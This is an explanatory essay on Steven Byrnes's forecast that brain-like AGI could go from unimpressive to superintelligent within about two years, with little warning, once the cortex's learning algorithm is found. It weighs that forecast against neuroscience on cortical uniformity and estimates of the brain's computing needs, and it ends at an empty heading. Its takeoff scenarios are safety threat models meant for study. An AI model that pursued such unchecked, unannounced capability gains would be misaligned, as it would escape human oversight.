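# The risk of abrupt brain-like AGI once a cortical learning algorithm is understood

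## The forecast and the claims it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can work out how to do almost any intellectual task a person can, without people stepping in. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that would learn and reason by the main principles of the human brain. Nobody has built it, because nobody knows how the cortex learns from experience. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which does most perception, planning and reasoning. Some researchers think that not knowing how it learns is the main obstacle, and that AI would change abruptly once somebody found out.

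The best-known statement of that view is *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), a long post by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research. In it, Byrnes forecasts that a small group will find a new kind of AI and take it from unimpressive to superintelligent with a few chips, little further research and almost no warning. Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes estimates that the transition will take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would take a system past both the point where it first looks relevant to AGI and the point of superintelligence, perhaps within the same week. The field's slang for such a jump is "foom". The more formal term, sharp takeoff, means going from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in months or less, or at most about two years.

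The system at the end of that passage would not know everything. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, if the subject never came up in its training. But after a day of study, equivalent at its speed to months or years, it would understand the subject better than any human expert. Byrnes expects no product launch before then. The developers would probably still be testing the system, and the rest of the world would be much as it is now, with better chatbots.

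### The cortex and learning from scratch

The human cortex has roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories to explain the layers, and the simulations behind some of them are toy models. Byrnes takes this as proof that no theory is yet both correct and complete, since anyone who had such a theory could use it to write a program that does what the cortex does.

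A learning algorithm is a procedure for changing a system in response to experience so that it does better later. In an artificial neural network, it changes the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Programmers start the weights at random, so the first outputs are useless. For each example, the algorithm measures how far off the output was and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network becomes useful. The strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, is the usual candidate for the brain's counterpart of a weight, though neuroscientists dispute this.

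Byrnes thinks the cortex starts life in the same condition. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), he defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its early outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within one lifetime. This is a weaker claim than the "blank slate", because genes still supply the learning rule, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns. They don't supply the learned content, just as a newborn has an innate ability to store memories but few memories. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum all learn this way, and by his count they make up more than 90 per cent of the brain.

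Part of the appeal of this idea comes from the size of the genome. Kerstjens and Zador's *Could a computer scientist build a brain?* compares about 1 gigabyte of genetic instructions with some 10 billion neurons. That is less than one bit per neuron, so the genome cannot list the connections between them. The detail has to come from compact rules of development, chance, or learning. The comparison does not show how much each contributes, and a gigabyte could encode a very complicated learning procedure as well as a simple one.

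A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, also begins with random weights, so in Byrnes's sense it too learns from scratch. It differs in that developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, adjusting its weights to make the writer's actual choice more probable. This is called imitation learning, because the model learns to produce what people produced in the same situation. Later training adds practice on tasks with rewards, but Byrnes credits the power of LLMs almost entirely to imitation, which he thinks gives them human knowledge quickly but can't take them far beyond what people already know.

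Byrnes points out that a child who doesn't follow a remark says "huh?" instead of repeating it, and that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. An LLM trained on data without grammar would not start producing it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Nicaraguan children had each other to talk to. He prefers to compare brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy.

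If squirrels and people have cortexes that run similar algorithms, something else must explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status. Byrnes's explanation, in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), divides the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem, mainly the cortex, learns from scratch. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs routines specified by the genes and sends the Learning Subsystem the reward signals that shape what it learns. It can also act alone when learning by error would be too dangerous. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run. Anyone building a brain-like AGI would need to write some Steering Subsystem for it. Byrnes thinks a short one would be enough, with a drive for curiosity and perhaps another that draws attention to people and their language. He considers the other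 human drives, including the social instincts, optional for intelligence.

### Six claims

The forecast bundles together several claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

1. **The cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm.** This goes further than learning from scratch, which would be compatible with thousands of different procedures in different places. If the cortex is such a patchwork, there is no single discovery to make, and brain-like AGI would arrive in pieces that people could see coming. Byrnes has a fallback: the whole brain's design still has to fit in the genome, and that one design went on to invent farming, science and rockets without modification. The fallback supports the possibility of AGI better than it supports suddenness.

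2. **The algorithm differs from current deep learning and is more powerful.** If the cortex does roughly what artificial networks already do, learning its secret would add little. A researcher sympathetic to Byrnes, writing in the magazine Asterisk, comes close to this position. In that essay, modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and the neglected ingredient is the training signals. The missing knowledge would then sit mostly in the Steering Subsystem, and it might consist of hundreds or thousands of separate signals.

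3. **It needs only modest computing power.** Byrnes guesses at something like one gaming graphics chip, even for training. If training needs a large data centre, the small group drops out of the story. A few firms and governments would be the only candidates, and regulators who watch data centres would have something to watch. Takeoff could still be sharp, because the data centres built for LLMs would stand ready to run the new algorithm (a hardware overhang).

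4. **It can be trained quickly.** Byrnes expects weeks for what takes a person two decades. If a brain-like system has to live through years of experience in order, every attempt takes years, the two-year limit fails, and outsiders might get to watch the system grow up.

5. **Little research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence.** Byrnes's guess is 30 person-years at most. If the first version needs thousands of further improvements, its developers would have reason to sell weaker versions along the way, rivals would copy them, and governments would have time to react. The word "abrupt" rests mostly on this claim.

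6. **LLMs do not get there first.** If they do, brain-like AGI would emerge into a world that other AI had already transformed, and the picture of an ordinary, unprepared world goes.

The forecast's six claims tend to be true together, so the forecast is more likely than the product of their separate probabilities, which would be about 26 per cent if each claim had an 80 per cent chance. Byrnes expects little further research mainly because of the algorithm's simplicity, and low computing requirements would also speed up training, since researchers could run many experiments side by side. The claim about LLMs depends least on the others.

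This claim is also the one that events have challenged most. On the rival view, LLMs reach superintelligence by automating AI research. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress was at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and revised that to about 75 per cent in July. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same of his company's GPT-6 Astra model. The AGI Society (2026) noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* that neither had defined the term.

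Byrnes's bar for AGI is a system that could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. He believes LLMs will never do this, but he explicitly declined to argue for that belief in the 2025 post. In December, in *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) repeated that the brain's learning algorithm is different from LLMs and more powerful, and described his concern as the same one he has had since 2019. He also thinks it would matter little if LLMs discovered the new algorithm themselves, because the more dangerous period would still begin after the discovery. The *Asterisk* essayist, however, concludes that if LLMs suffice for AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for understanding AI safety.

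### Earlier versions of the argument

The dispute over sudden takeoff is older than LLMs. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought an AI might improve itself repeatedly, with each gain helping it make the next, and quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world, and compared it to a similar real case, the work of Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers were suited to this kind of loop. His team first publicly demonstrated the mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed.

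Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users on top of the few key ones. Applied to brain-like AGI, this contradicts claim 5, that little research remains after the first impressive version. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how directly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities, and that this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart is only one case, and people still had to do the thinking when they used his tools.

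Byrnes shares Yudkowsky's conclusion and drops the mechanism. He explains the difference with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work on superintelligence:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. As Byrnes reads *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, and takeoff is sharp only because automated researchers supply effort that rises even faster. He expects recalcitrance to be low once people have the right algorithm, so a few human researchers working at an ordinary pace would be enough for a sharp takeoff. Self-improvement might then shorten the last part of an already short takeoff. But he thinks an AI that excels at AI research would do so because of a general competence that extends to every other field, so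 the critical stage would already have passed.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes a similar scenario. The paper examines how to tell when AGI has come within reach of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. It calls this stage the runway, which a field reaches when theory has divided the problem into many well-defined parts that teams can work on at once. In the "no runway" scenario, the field never reaches this stage, and a single discovery in mathematics, cognitive neuroscience or computer science promptly enables AGI. The discovery takes almost no resources to implement and uses the untapped potential of existing hardware and software.

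Levin and Maas would find this surprising, because the most comparable precedents, such as the atomic bomb, the moon landing and the Human Genome Project, all took large-scale engineering. But these are all megaprojects, which need large-scale engineering by definition. In Levin and Maas's scenario, AI also improves steadily before the discovery, which then unlocks systems that already exist, whereas in Byrnes's the discovery comes from an obscure line of research that looks worse than LLMs until shortly before it overtakes them.

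### Which evidence bears on which claim

Neuroscientists can test claim 1, that the cortex runs one simple algorithm, by comparing cortical areas or by looking for useful behaviour in newborns that the cortex produces before it has learned anything. It is easier to show that all areas run the same algorithm than to show that the algorithm is simple, since they could all share a very intricate one. Companies' attempts to build a cortical algorithm are more direct evidence about simplicity, but repeated failure fits both a simple algorithm that is hard to find and the absence of one.

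The natural test of claim 2, the difference from deep learning, is to give people and machines the same thing to learn and count how much data each needs. If people needed less, that would point to a better algorithm only if evolution had not already given them part of the answer. Claim 4, fast training, is tested by work on how far one learner can merge the experience of many copies.

Estimates of how much computation the brain performs bear on claim 3, but they apply to an efficient algorithm, and the first version may be inefficient. A commenter replying to *Foom & Doom 1* expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The behaviour of current AI is the most direct evidence on claim 6. Forecasts of when each route might arrive also matter, because that claim describes a race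 between the routes.

Claim 5 is the hardest to test. Nobody can measure the gap between the first impressive brain-like system and superintelligence while no such system exists. Byrnes expects the field to look like a backwater until very late, so its present obscurity is weak evidence for or against the claim. That leaves analogies, which people interpret differently. Byrnes cites the small amount of extra work that took AlphaZero from skilled human play to far beyond it. The commenter replies that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to cover the same range.

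## Evidence from neuroscience that the cortex runs one learning algorithm

The idea that the whole cortex works in one way goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist who studied the cortical areas for touch. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of a small circuit, which process signals in much the same way everywhere. On this view, one area handles vision because its signals come from the eyes, and another handles movement because its output goes to the muscles. In the essay's best-known line, quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor" about the motor cortex, and nothing intrinsically sensory about the sensory cortex.

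The modern form of the idea is cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same learning procedure on different inputs. Mountcastle proposed only a shared way of processing signals. Jeff Hawkins, who later co-founded the AI company Numenta, turned this into a common "algorithm" in a 2004 book. Byrnes's forecast requires a shared learning rule, which is different from shared processing. Two areas could process signals alike in adults after learning by different rules, or they could learn by the same rule and end up processing signals quite differently.

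Anatomy made the proposal attractive. Mountcastle's basic unit was the minicolumn, a vertical cord of neurons that forms as young cells migrate into place. If the cortex is made of such units, a discovery about one holds for all of them. Other nervous tissue does repeat in this way, including the cerebellum and the part of a fly's brain that handles vision. *Is the cerebral cortex modular?* (1990) is sceptical of the proposal but accepts both that inference and the examples of repetition. But even anatomically identical units would not show that the cortex runs one learning algorithm, because minicolumns that look the same under a microscope might change their synapses in different ways.

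### Ferrets that saw with the auditory cortex

If one procedure serves every area, an area should learn to use input that normally goes to another area. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000), which compared six ferrets operated on one day after birth with normal ferrets. The researchers cut off the usual input to the auditory relay in the thalamus, which passes sensory signals to the cortex, and destroyed a midbrain area where many fibres from the eye normally end. The fibres grew into the auditory relay instead, and the relay passed visual signals to the auditory cortex along its ordinary connections.

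In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer similar angles sit together in patches. These patches form a map with "pinwheels", points around which the preferred angle turns full circle. The auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets developed all of these features. Its neurons were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex, but its map was cruder, with larger, less regular patches and about a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre. The wiring inside the cortex also changed. A tracer injected at one spot marked about 12 patches of connected cells, the same number as in visual cortex, compared with about four in normal auditory cortex.

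A companion experiment tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights. After the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, the ferrets still responded to lights shown to that side as lights. They could also tell apart gratings of different fineness, though their vision was less sharp than normal. They lost most of their ability to respond to the lights as lights once the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

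This is the best experimental evidence for a shared procedure, because the researchers changed the input and left the cortex alone, but it has limits. The crude map might mean that auditory cortex keeps some built-in properties. Sur took that view in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, saying that input does not "write on a blank slate". But some of the shortfall may come from the input, because the rewired cortex got its signals mostly from a different class of retinal cell than visual cortex does. The experiment also compared two primary sensory areas, the first cortical areas to receive visual and auditory signals, which are probably more alike than any other two areas with different jobs.

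Tamar Makin and John Krakauer, two neuroscientists who dispute much of the evidence for cortical flexibility, argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) that an area has been reorganised only if it gets a new kind of input, performs a computation it does not normally perform, and thereby supports new behaviour. They accept that the ferrets meet the first two conditions but doubt the third, because the new computation was tuning to angles, which detecting a light does not require. Telling gratings apart is harder than detecting a light, but a ferret could do that without using angle either. Makin and Krakauer suspect that primary sensory areas share a basic circuit, which amplifies incoming signals and suppresses neighbouring ones. Nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres from the eye had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks that circuit.

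Their explanation is less damaging to cortical uniformity than the paper's title suggests. Sur's group had already proposed that primary sensory areas perform similar stock operations whatever the sense, which is close to what a believer in uniformity would say. It is still unclear whether the areas share a fixed circuit or a rule for learning circuits. The changed wiring favours a rule, since the input altered connections inside the cortex that the surgeons never touched, but it doesn't reveal what the rule is.

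### Visual cortex in people born blind

Blindness is a natural version of the experiment that requires no surgery and allows a wider range of tasks. Brain scans in the 1990s showed activity in the visual cortex of blind people reading Braille. Researchers then used magnetic pulses through the skull to briefly disrupt the visual cortex, and blind readers made twice as many errors as when the coil was not stimulating the brain.

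Makin and Krakauer find the second result suspicious. The pulses impaired Braille reading more over the visual cortex than over the touch area for the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex was only assisting with touch. Later work with the same method disrupted blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have had little to do with touch. The effects of the pulses can also spread to other areas. For the brain scans, they propose a simpler explanation, that everybody has links from the other senses to visual areas and blindness strengthens them. Sighted people who learn Braille by touch also activate a visual area for written words. When blind people hear the sounds of different kinds of object, activity in one part of their visual cortex distinguishes the objects much as it does in sighted people who see them.

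The same pattern turns up in cats born deaf, which are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of vision. This advantage vanished when researchers temporarily disabled an auditory area that normally locates sounds by cooling it. The area seems to have still been locating things, but using vision instead of sound. Cooling the primary auditory cortex made no difference to the cats' vision. This is consistent with the ferret experiments, because surgeons had routed signals from the eye to the ferrets' primary auditory cortex, and an area that gets no visual signals can't learn to see, whatever its learning rule.

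Language and mathematics are harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) bases its case for flexibility on visual areas in blind people that respond to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of equations, responses unlike anything visual cortex does in sighted people. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (2026), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues consider the strict definition of reorganisation reasonable but think that strengthening existing links cannot account for responses this selective. In some studies, blind people with more of this activity also did better on tests of grammar. Makin and Krakauer argue that the experiments on complex tasks have too many confounds to show that the primary visual cortex has taken on language.

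This part of the dispute matters most for the forecast. An area that switches from processing edges to processing grammar would be close to what a general learning algorithm predicts, whereas an area that always processes shape, whichever sense supplies it, could be a specialist with a flexible input. The evidence on timing is mixed. Visual areas respond more strongly to language in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults, as one would expect if the cortex were most flexible early in life, but Xiao and colleagues also cite a visual area that comes to process voices after later blindness. In two-week-old infants, most visual areas are already more closely coupled to the prefrontal cortex than to the areas for touch and hearing, as they are in blind adults. Those connections would help a visual area pick up language whether it was a general learner or had a latent capacity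 for language.

Brain damage around birth gives weaker support for a single learning algorithm. Byrnes notes that infants sometimes recover fully, and infers that human intelligence doesn't need all of the cortex's fine specialisation. But Makin and Krakauer report that most children who have a stroke at that age are left with lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception, because it can develop on the right side of the brain when the left is damaged. However, it does so in the matching areas, which already take some part in language in healthy people. If any patch of cortex could learn anything, we would expect better recoveries and less predictable locations. A stroke can also destroy the long-distance fibres that would carry input to a new site, though, so poor recovery doesn't necessarily reflect a limit of the learning rule.

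### Differences between areas

Cortical areas differ visibly. Some old parts of the cortex have three layers, most have six, and the visual cortex of primates has more. One widely used map divides the human cortex into 180 areas. Many areas, but not all, have tiny granule cells in the fourth layer, where much of the input arrives. Areas also differ in the shapes of their neurons and in their connections.

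Byrnes accepts all of this in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* and treats the differences as settings of one learning algorithm, which can run at different speeds and with different large-scale wiring and training signals in different places. He thinks somebody who understood one area would be well on the way to understanding the rest. As evidence, he notes that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. A program for sorting lists can't change by small steps into one for solving logic puzzles and stay useful throughout, but a neural network can gain or lose layers and keep working. The argument is clever, but it relies on a smooth change in anatomy, and nobody has seen whether the learning rule also changes smoothly.

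This reply risks making uniformity unfalsifiable, since any new difference can be called a setting. It matters more how many settings there are and whether an engineer would have to get them right. Byrnes argues that engineers could copy many of them from the neuroscience literature and do without others. The first part is optimistic, because a map of 180 cortical areas shows where the borders are but not what learning rate to use on either side of one. Byrnes also says, fairly, that his wider case doesn't depend on strict uniformity. His forecast could still hold, with some complications, if the cortex used 10 related learning rules, but not if it used 10,000 unrelated ones.

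The Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work cites indirect evidence from a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, in which a disproportionate share of cell types belong to the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits a brain with a fairly generic learner and an elaborate set of innate drives. But cell types are a poor guide to algorithms. Byrnes observes that the same chemical change at a synapse could serve a general learning system or a simple counter, like a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive with each fight it wins. If that's right, even a complete catalogue of the cells and their chemistry would not be enough to work out the cortical algorithm.

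### Newborns and the starting structure

If all areas of the cortex run the same learning algorithm but do different things, those differences must be learned. Evidence that the cortex does something useful before it has learned anything would therefore count against both the idea that it is uniform and the idea that it learns from scratch.

Byrnes cites developmental psychologists who think that the cortex contributes nothing to a newborn's movements of the eyes, face and limbs, and that its control develops slowly over the first year or more. He also acknowledges that the evidence is hard to interpret. For decades researchers have argued over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, since babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, an infant has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may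 start in the womb. When a newborn does something useful, it is also difficult to show which part of the brain is responsible.

Another of his arguments starts from the granule cells, whose wiring seems to be random at the smallest scale. Genetically identical fruit flies, for example, have different connections in a comparable part of their brains. The meaning of a random layer's signals can't be fixed in advance, so whatever receives them has to learn it. The argument works best for the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion granule cells. It is weaker for the cortex, where only some areas have them and other inputs might bypass them.

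People who gain a sense late are the hardest cases to explain if the cortex learns from scratch. Children blind from birth, some as old as 12, could see something immediately after surgeons removed their cataracts. They also saw the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one bar look longer than another. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the basic organisation of visual cortex is in place without visual experience. Light that got through the cataracts could also explain the results, as could the brainstem's separate visual system. Makin and Krakauer answer the first explanation by citing a study in which fish developed working visual circuits without any neural activity during development, but fish have no six-layered cortex, and Byrnes would expect innate circuits in the rest of the brain.

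People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" draw the stronger conclusion that the cortex begins life as a partly trained network, with useful behaviour already in its connections. If they are right, discovering the learning rule would provide only part of what makes people intelligent. The rest would have to come from longer training or from copying the starting structure. This would weaken the forecast's claims about speed and computing power more directly than its claim that one rule exists.

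### What the genome can and cannot limit

For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, Byrnes argues that the algorithm's complexity is limited because the brain's design has to fit in the genome. This argument doesn't rely on evidence from the cortex itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, even though people, unlike chimpanzees, can do physics.

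The genome sets only a loose upper limit on the algorithm's complexity. A gigabyte would hold about 20 million lines of computer code at 50 characters a line, and a programmer can write the core of an LLM's training procedure in a few hundred lines. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the true limit is lower, but nobody knows by how much. The argument rules out an algorithm with a separate, unrelated rule for each of the cortex's 100 million units, but not one that would take a large team many years to reconstruct.

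Genetic instructions can be short and still hard to interpret. Genes specify proteins, which steer the growth of cells, and the learning rule results from how those cells behave together. It isn't written out in the genome as it would be in a program. Biologists already have the complete genome, but that doesn't bring them much closer to knowing how the cortex learns.

The comparison with chimpanzees is more informative. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently, so whatever makes people better at abstract thought is probably a modest change to a design the two species share, such as more of the same tissue or a few adjusted settings. This is consistent with an algorithm that gets much more powerful as it grows. We can infer little from it about how complicated the shared design is, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to work on that. People also have language and accumulated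 culture, and a small genetic change that let them learn from each other might account for much of the gap.

Byrnes also expects the cortex's learning algorithm to be simple because humans invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in the ancestral environment. He argues that a brain that could invent it must rely on very general principles, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, and he can't see how a collection of special-purpose parts could do it. This is a reasonable intuition, and it applies better to the cortex's learning rule than to the drives and training signals that go with it.

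### Whether deep learning already resembles the cortex

Even if the cortex runs one simple algorithm (claim 1), the forecast also needs that algorithm to be different from deep learning (claim 2). The experiments on rewiring and blindness support claim 1, but they don't show whether claim 2 is true. Developers can train the same kind of network, a transformer, to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on the data. A ferret whose auditory cortex ran ordinary deep learning would probably have learned to see as well.

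The view that deep learning has already captured much of what the cortex does draws on real successes. The responses of dopamine neurons closely follow a quantity from machine learning, the difference between expected and actual reward. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program trained partly on stored experiences, much as the hippocampus replays memories. The Asterisk essayist, who thinks AI now lacks mainly the brain's training signals, cites both. But these neurons are in the midbrain, which Byrnes assigns to the Steering Subsystem, so the match concerns the reward signal more than how the cortex uses it.

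Neuroscientists also compare activity in trained networks with recordings from the brain. A close match shows that the two systems represent the world in similar ways, but this might happen because only a limited number of representations are useful. The same cortical area groups objects similarly in blind and sighted people, even though they learned about the objects through different senses. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence of a similar learning rule.

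The main technical objection to the resemblance concerns backpropagation, the method deep networks use to work out how each weight contributed to an error. The calculation runs backwards through the network and needs the same connection strengths as the forward pass. Synapses carry signals in one direction, and no known mechanism gives a return path matching strengths. Researchers have proposed many ways neurons might approximate backpropagation, and if one of them is right, the cortex could be doing deep learning through a different mechanism. Byrnes, who says he has not read all the proposals, guesses that passing errors back through several layers is difficult for neurons at best, and that evolution found ways to avoid it.

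Some historians and neuroscientists go further and reject the comparison between artificial networks and brains. Artificial networks descend from a simplified model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The historian of science Matthew Cobb, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), calls this model "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems are wired. He may well be right about the wiring, but the forecast depends on the calculation the cortex performs, which different wiring could also carry out.

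Byrnes argues that kinds of machine learning can differ a great deal, in reply to people who expect the cortical algorithm to be just another one. He cites a 2020 study which found that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, improved along different curves as they got more computing power. Both were trained by backpropagation on text, so the example shows that a network's design matters even when the learning rule stays the same. It doesn't show how different the cortex is from either. For that, Byrnes relies on things people can do that he thinks LLMs cannot, but this difference in performance could also come from better training signals, a useful genetic inheritance or 20 years of experience in a body.

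## How much computing power a brain-like AGI would need

A small group could use the cortex's algorithm only if it could afford the computers to run it. The forecast's third claim is that a brain-like AGI needs very little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics chip. Nobody can measure the requirement without the algorithm, but the brain already runs it, so researchers estimate how much computing power it would take to match the brain's activity.

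Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A computer's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second (FLOP/s). These numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10¹⁵ is a one followed by 15 zeros. The computing power needed to run a finished system at human pace is measured in FLOP/s, while the computation needed to train it is measured in total FLOP.

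### From synapses to arithmetic

Most estimates start from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a computing speed that would be enough to do everything the brain does, though the minimum could be much lower. He compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, then that many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer.

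Carlsmith's preferred method is to count the signals between neurons. A neuron communicates by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which passes through its synapses to other neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to calculate a spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning might need more, but he thinks it plausibly fits in the same range.

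In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith says he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts the chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. Some detailed models of single neurons suggest a requirement closer to the higher figure, which is a million times the lower one. The requirement would be lower if many neurons carry much the same signal, because a program would not have to model every one of them.

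He also tried scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second. Artificial networks that predict the firing of retinal cells use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times as much. Moravec left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating movement, and the networks may do a lot of unnecessary arithmetic. It is very hard to estimate how much computing power a piece of brain requires when nobody knows exactly what it computes.

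### The case for one gaming PC

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, used Carlsmith's method with lower inputs. He traced the figure of 10¹⁵ synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding, and settled on 10¹⁴. If neurons fire between 0.1 and 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes pass through synapses each second. At 1 FLOP per spike, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough, which he calls a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming chip of the time, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

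Byrnes therefore gave a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant as good at science as John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century. The median estimate from forecasters on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's bound, even though their system only had to pass an easier test.

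His main argument is that running an algorithm directly takes far less computation than simulating the hardware that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly. It could also get the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as the calculator multiplied them, but that would be thousands of times slower. Estimating the computing power needed by counting the brain's spikes is more like estimating what it would take to simulate the calculator. Someone who understood the cortical algorithm could write it in whatever form suits the chip.

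In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer who wanted an exact emulator struggled to get it running at full speed on a 3 gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less exact emulators had run the same games well on 25 megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

Those less demanding versions still used about eight times the console's clock speed, and their programmers had to patch them for particular games. The example is good evidence that faithful simulation is wasteful, but weaker evidence that a program could need less computing power than the original machine. Carlsmith's count is also much less detailed than a transistor-by-transistor simulation. At 1 FLOP per spike, it ignores nearly all of the chemistry inside a neuron, so the estimate already includes some of the saving. Byrnes would reduce the estimate by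 a further factor of perhaps 100, but admits that he offers no justification for the number. He keeps it as a safety margin and does not include it in the 10¹⁴.

Some circuits of around 30 neurons in the nervous system do nothing but produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace one with a single line of code that calculates a sine wave. It is unclear how much of the cortex could be simplified this way.

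### Memory

A chip must also store what the system has learned. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory.

Byrnes originally thought that 10 gigabytes would be enough to store a lifetime's knowledge. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge that LLMs also contain, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would compress to about 100 gigabytes and contained 100 times more of this knowledge than any person has. That implies 1 gigabyte for this tenth of the cortex and 10 for all of it. The chip reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times per second. One commenter objected that this estimate is circular because it assumes that an LLM of 2022 already stored everything that human language ability requires.

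In June 2024, after readers reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, Byrnes added a correction at the foot of the post raising his limit to 100 gigabytes. Holding that much data would take five RTX 4090s instead of one, or a single card that keeps fetching data from the PC's slower main memory.

The other correction distinguished what a system knows from how much it has room for. A learner probably needs a great deal of spare capacity to keep track of unlikely ideas in case evidence for them builds up. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one. Byrnes thinks a running AGI would need the spare capacity less than 1 per cent of the time, and he left his 75 per cent unchanged. But he also thinks a real AGI must keep learning while it works, in which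 case it could never discard that capacity. This correction could raise the memory requirement much more than the Kim Peek correction did, though nobody knows by how much.

### The lifetime anchor

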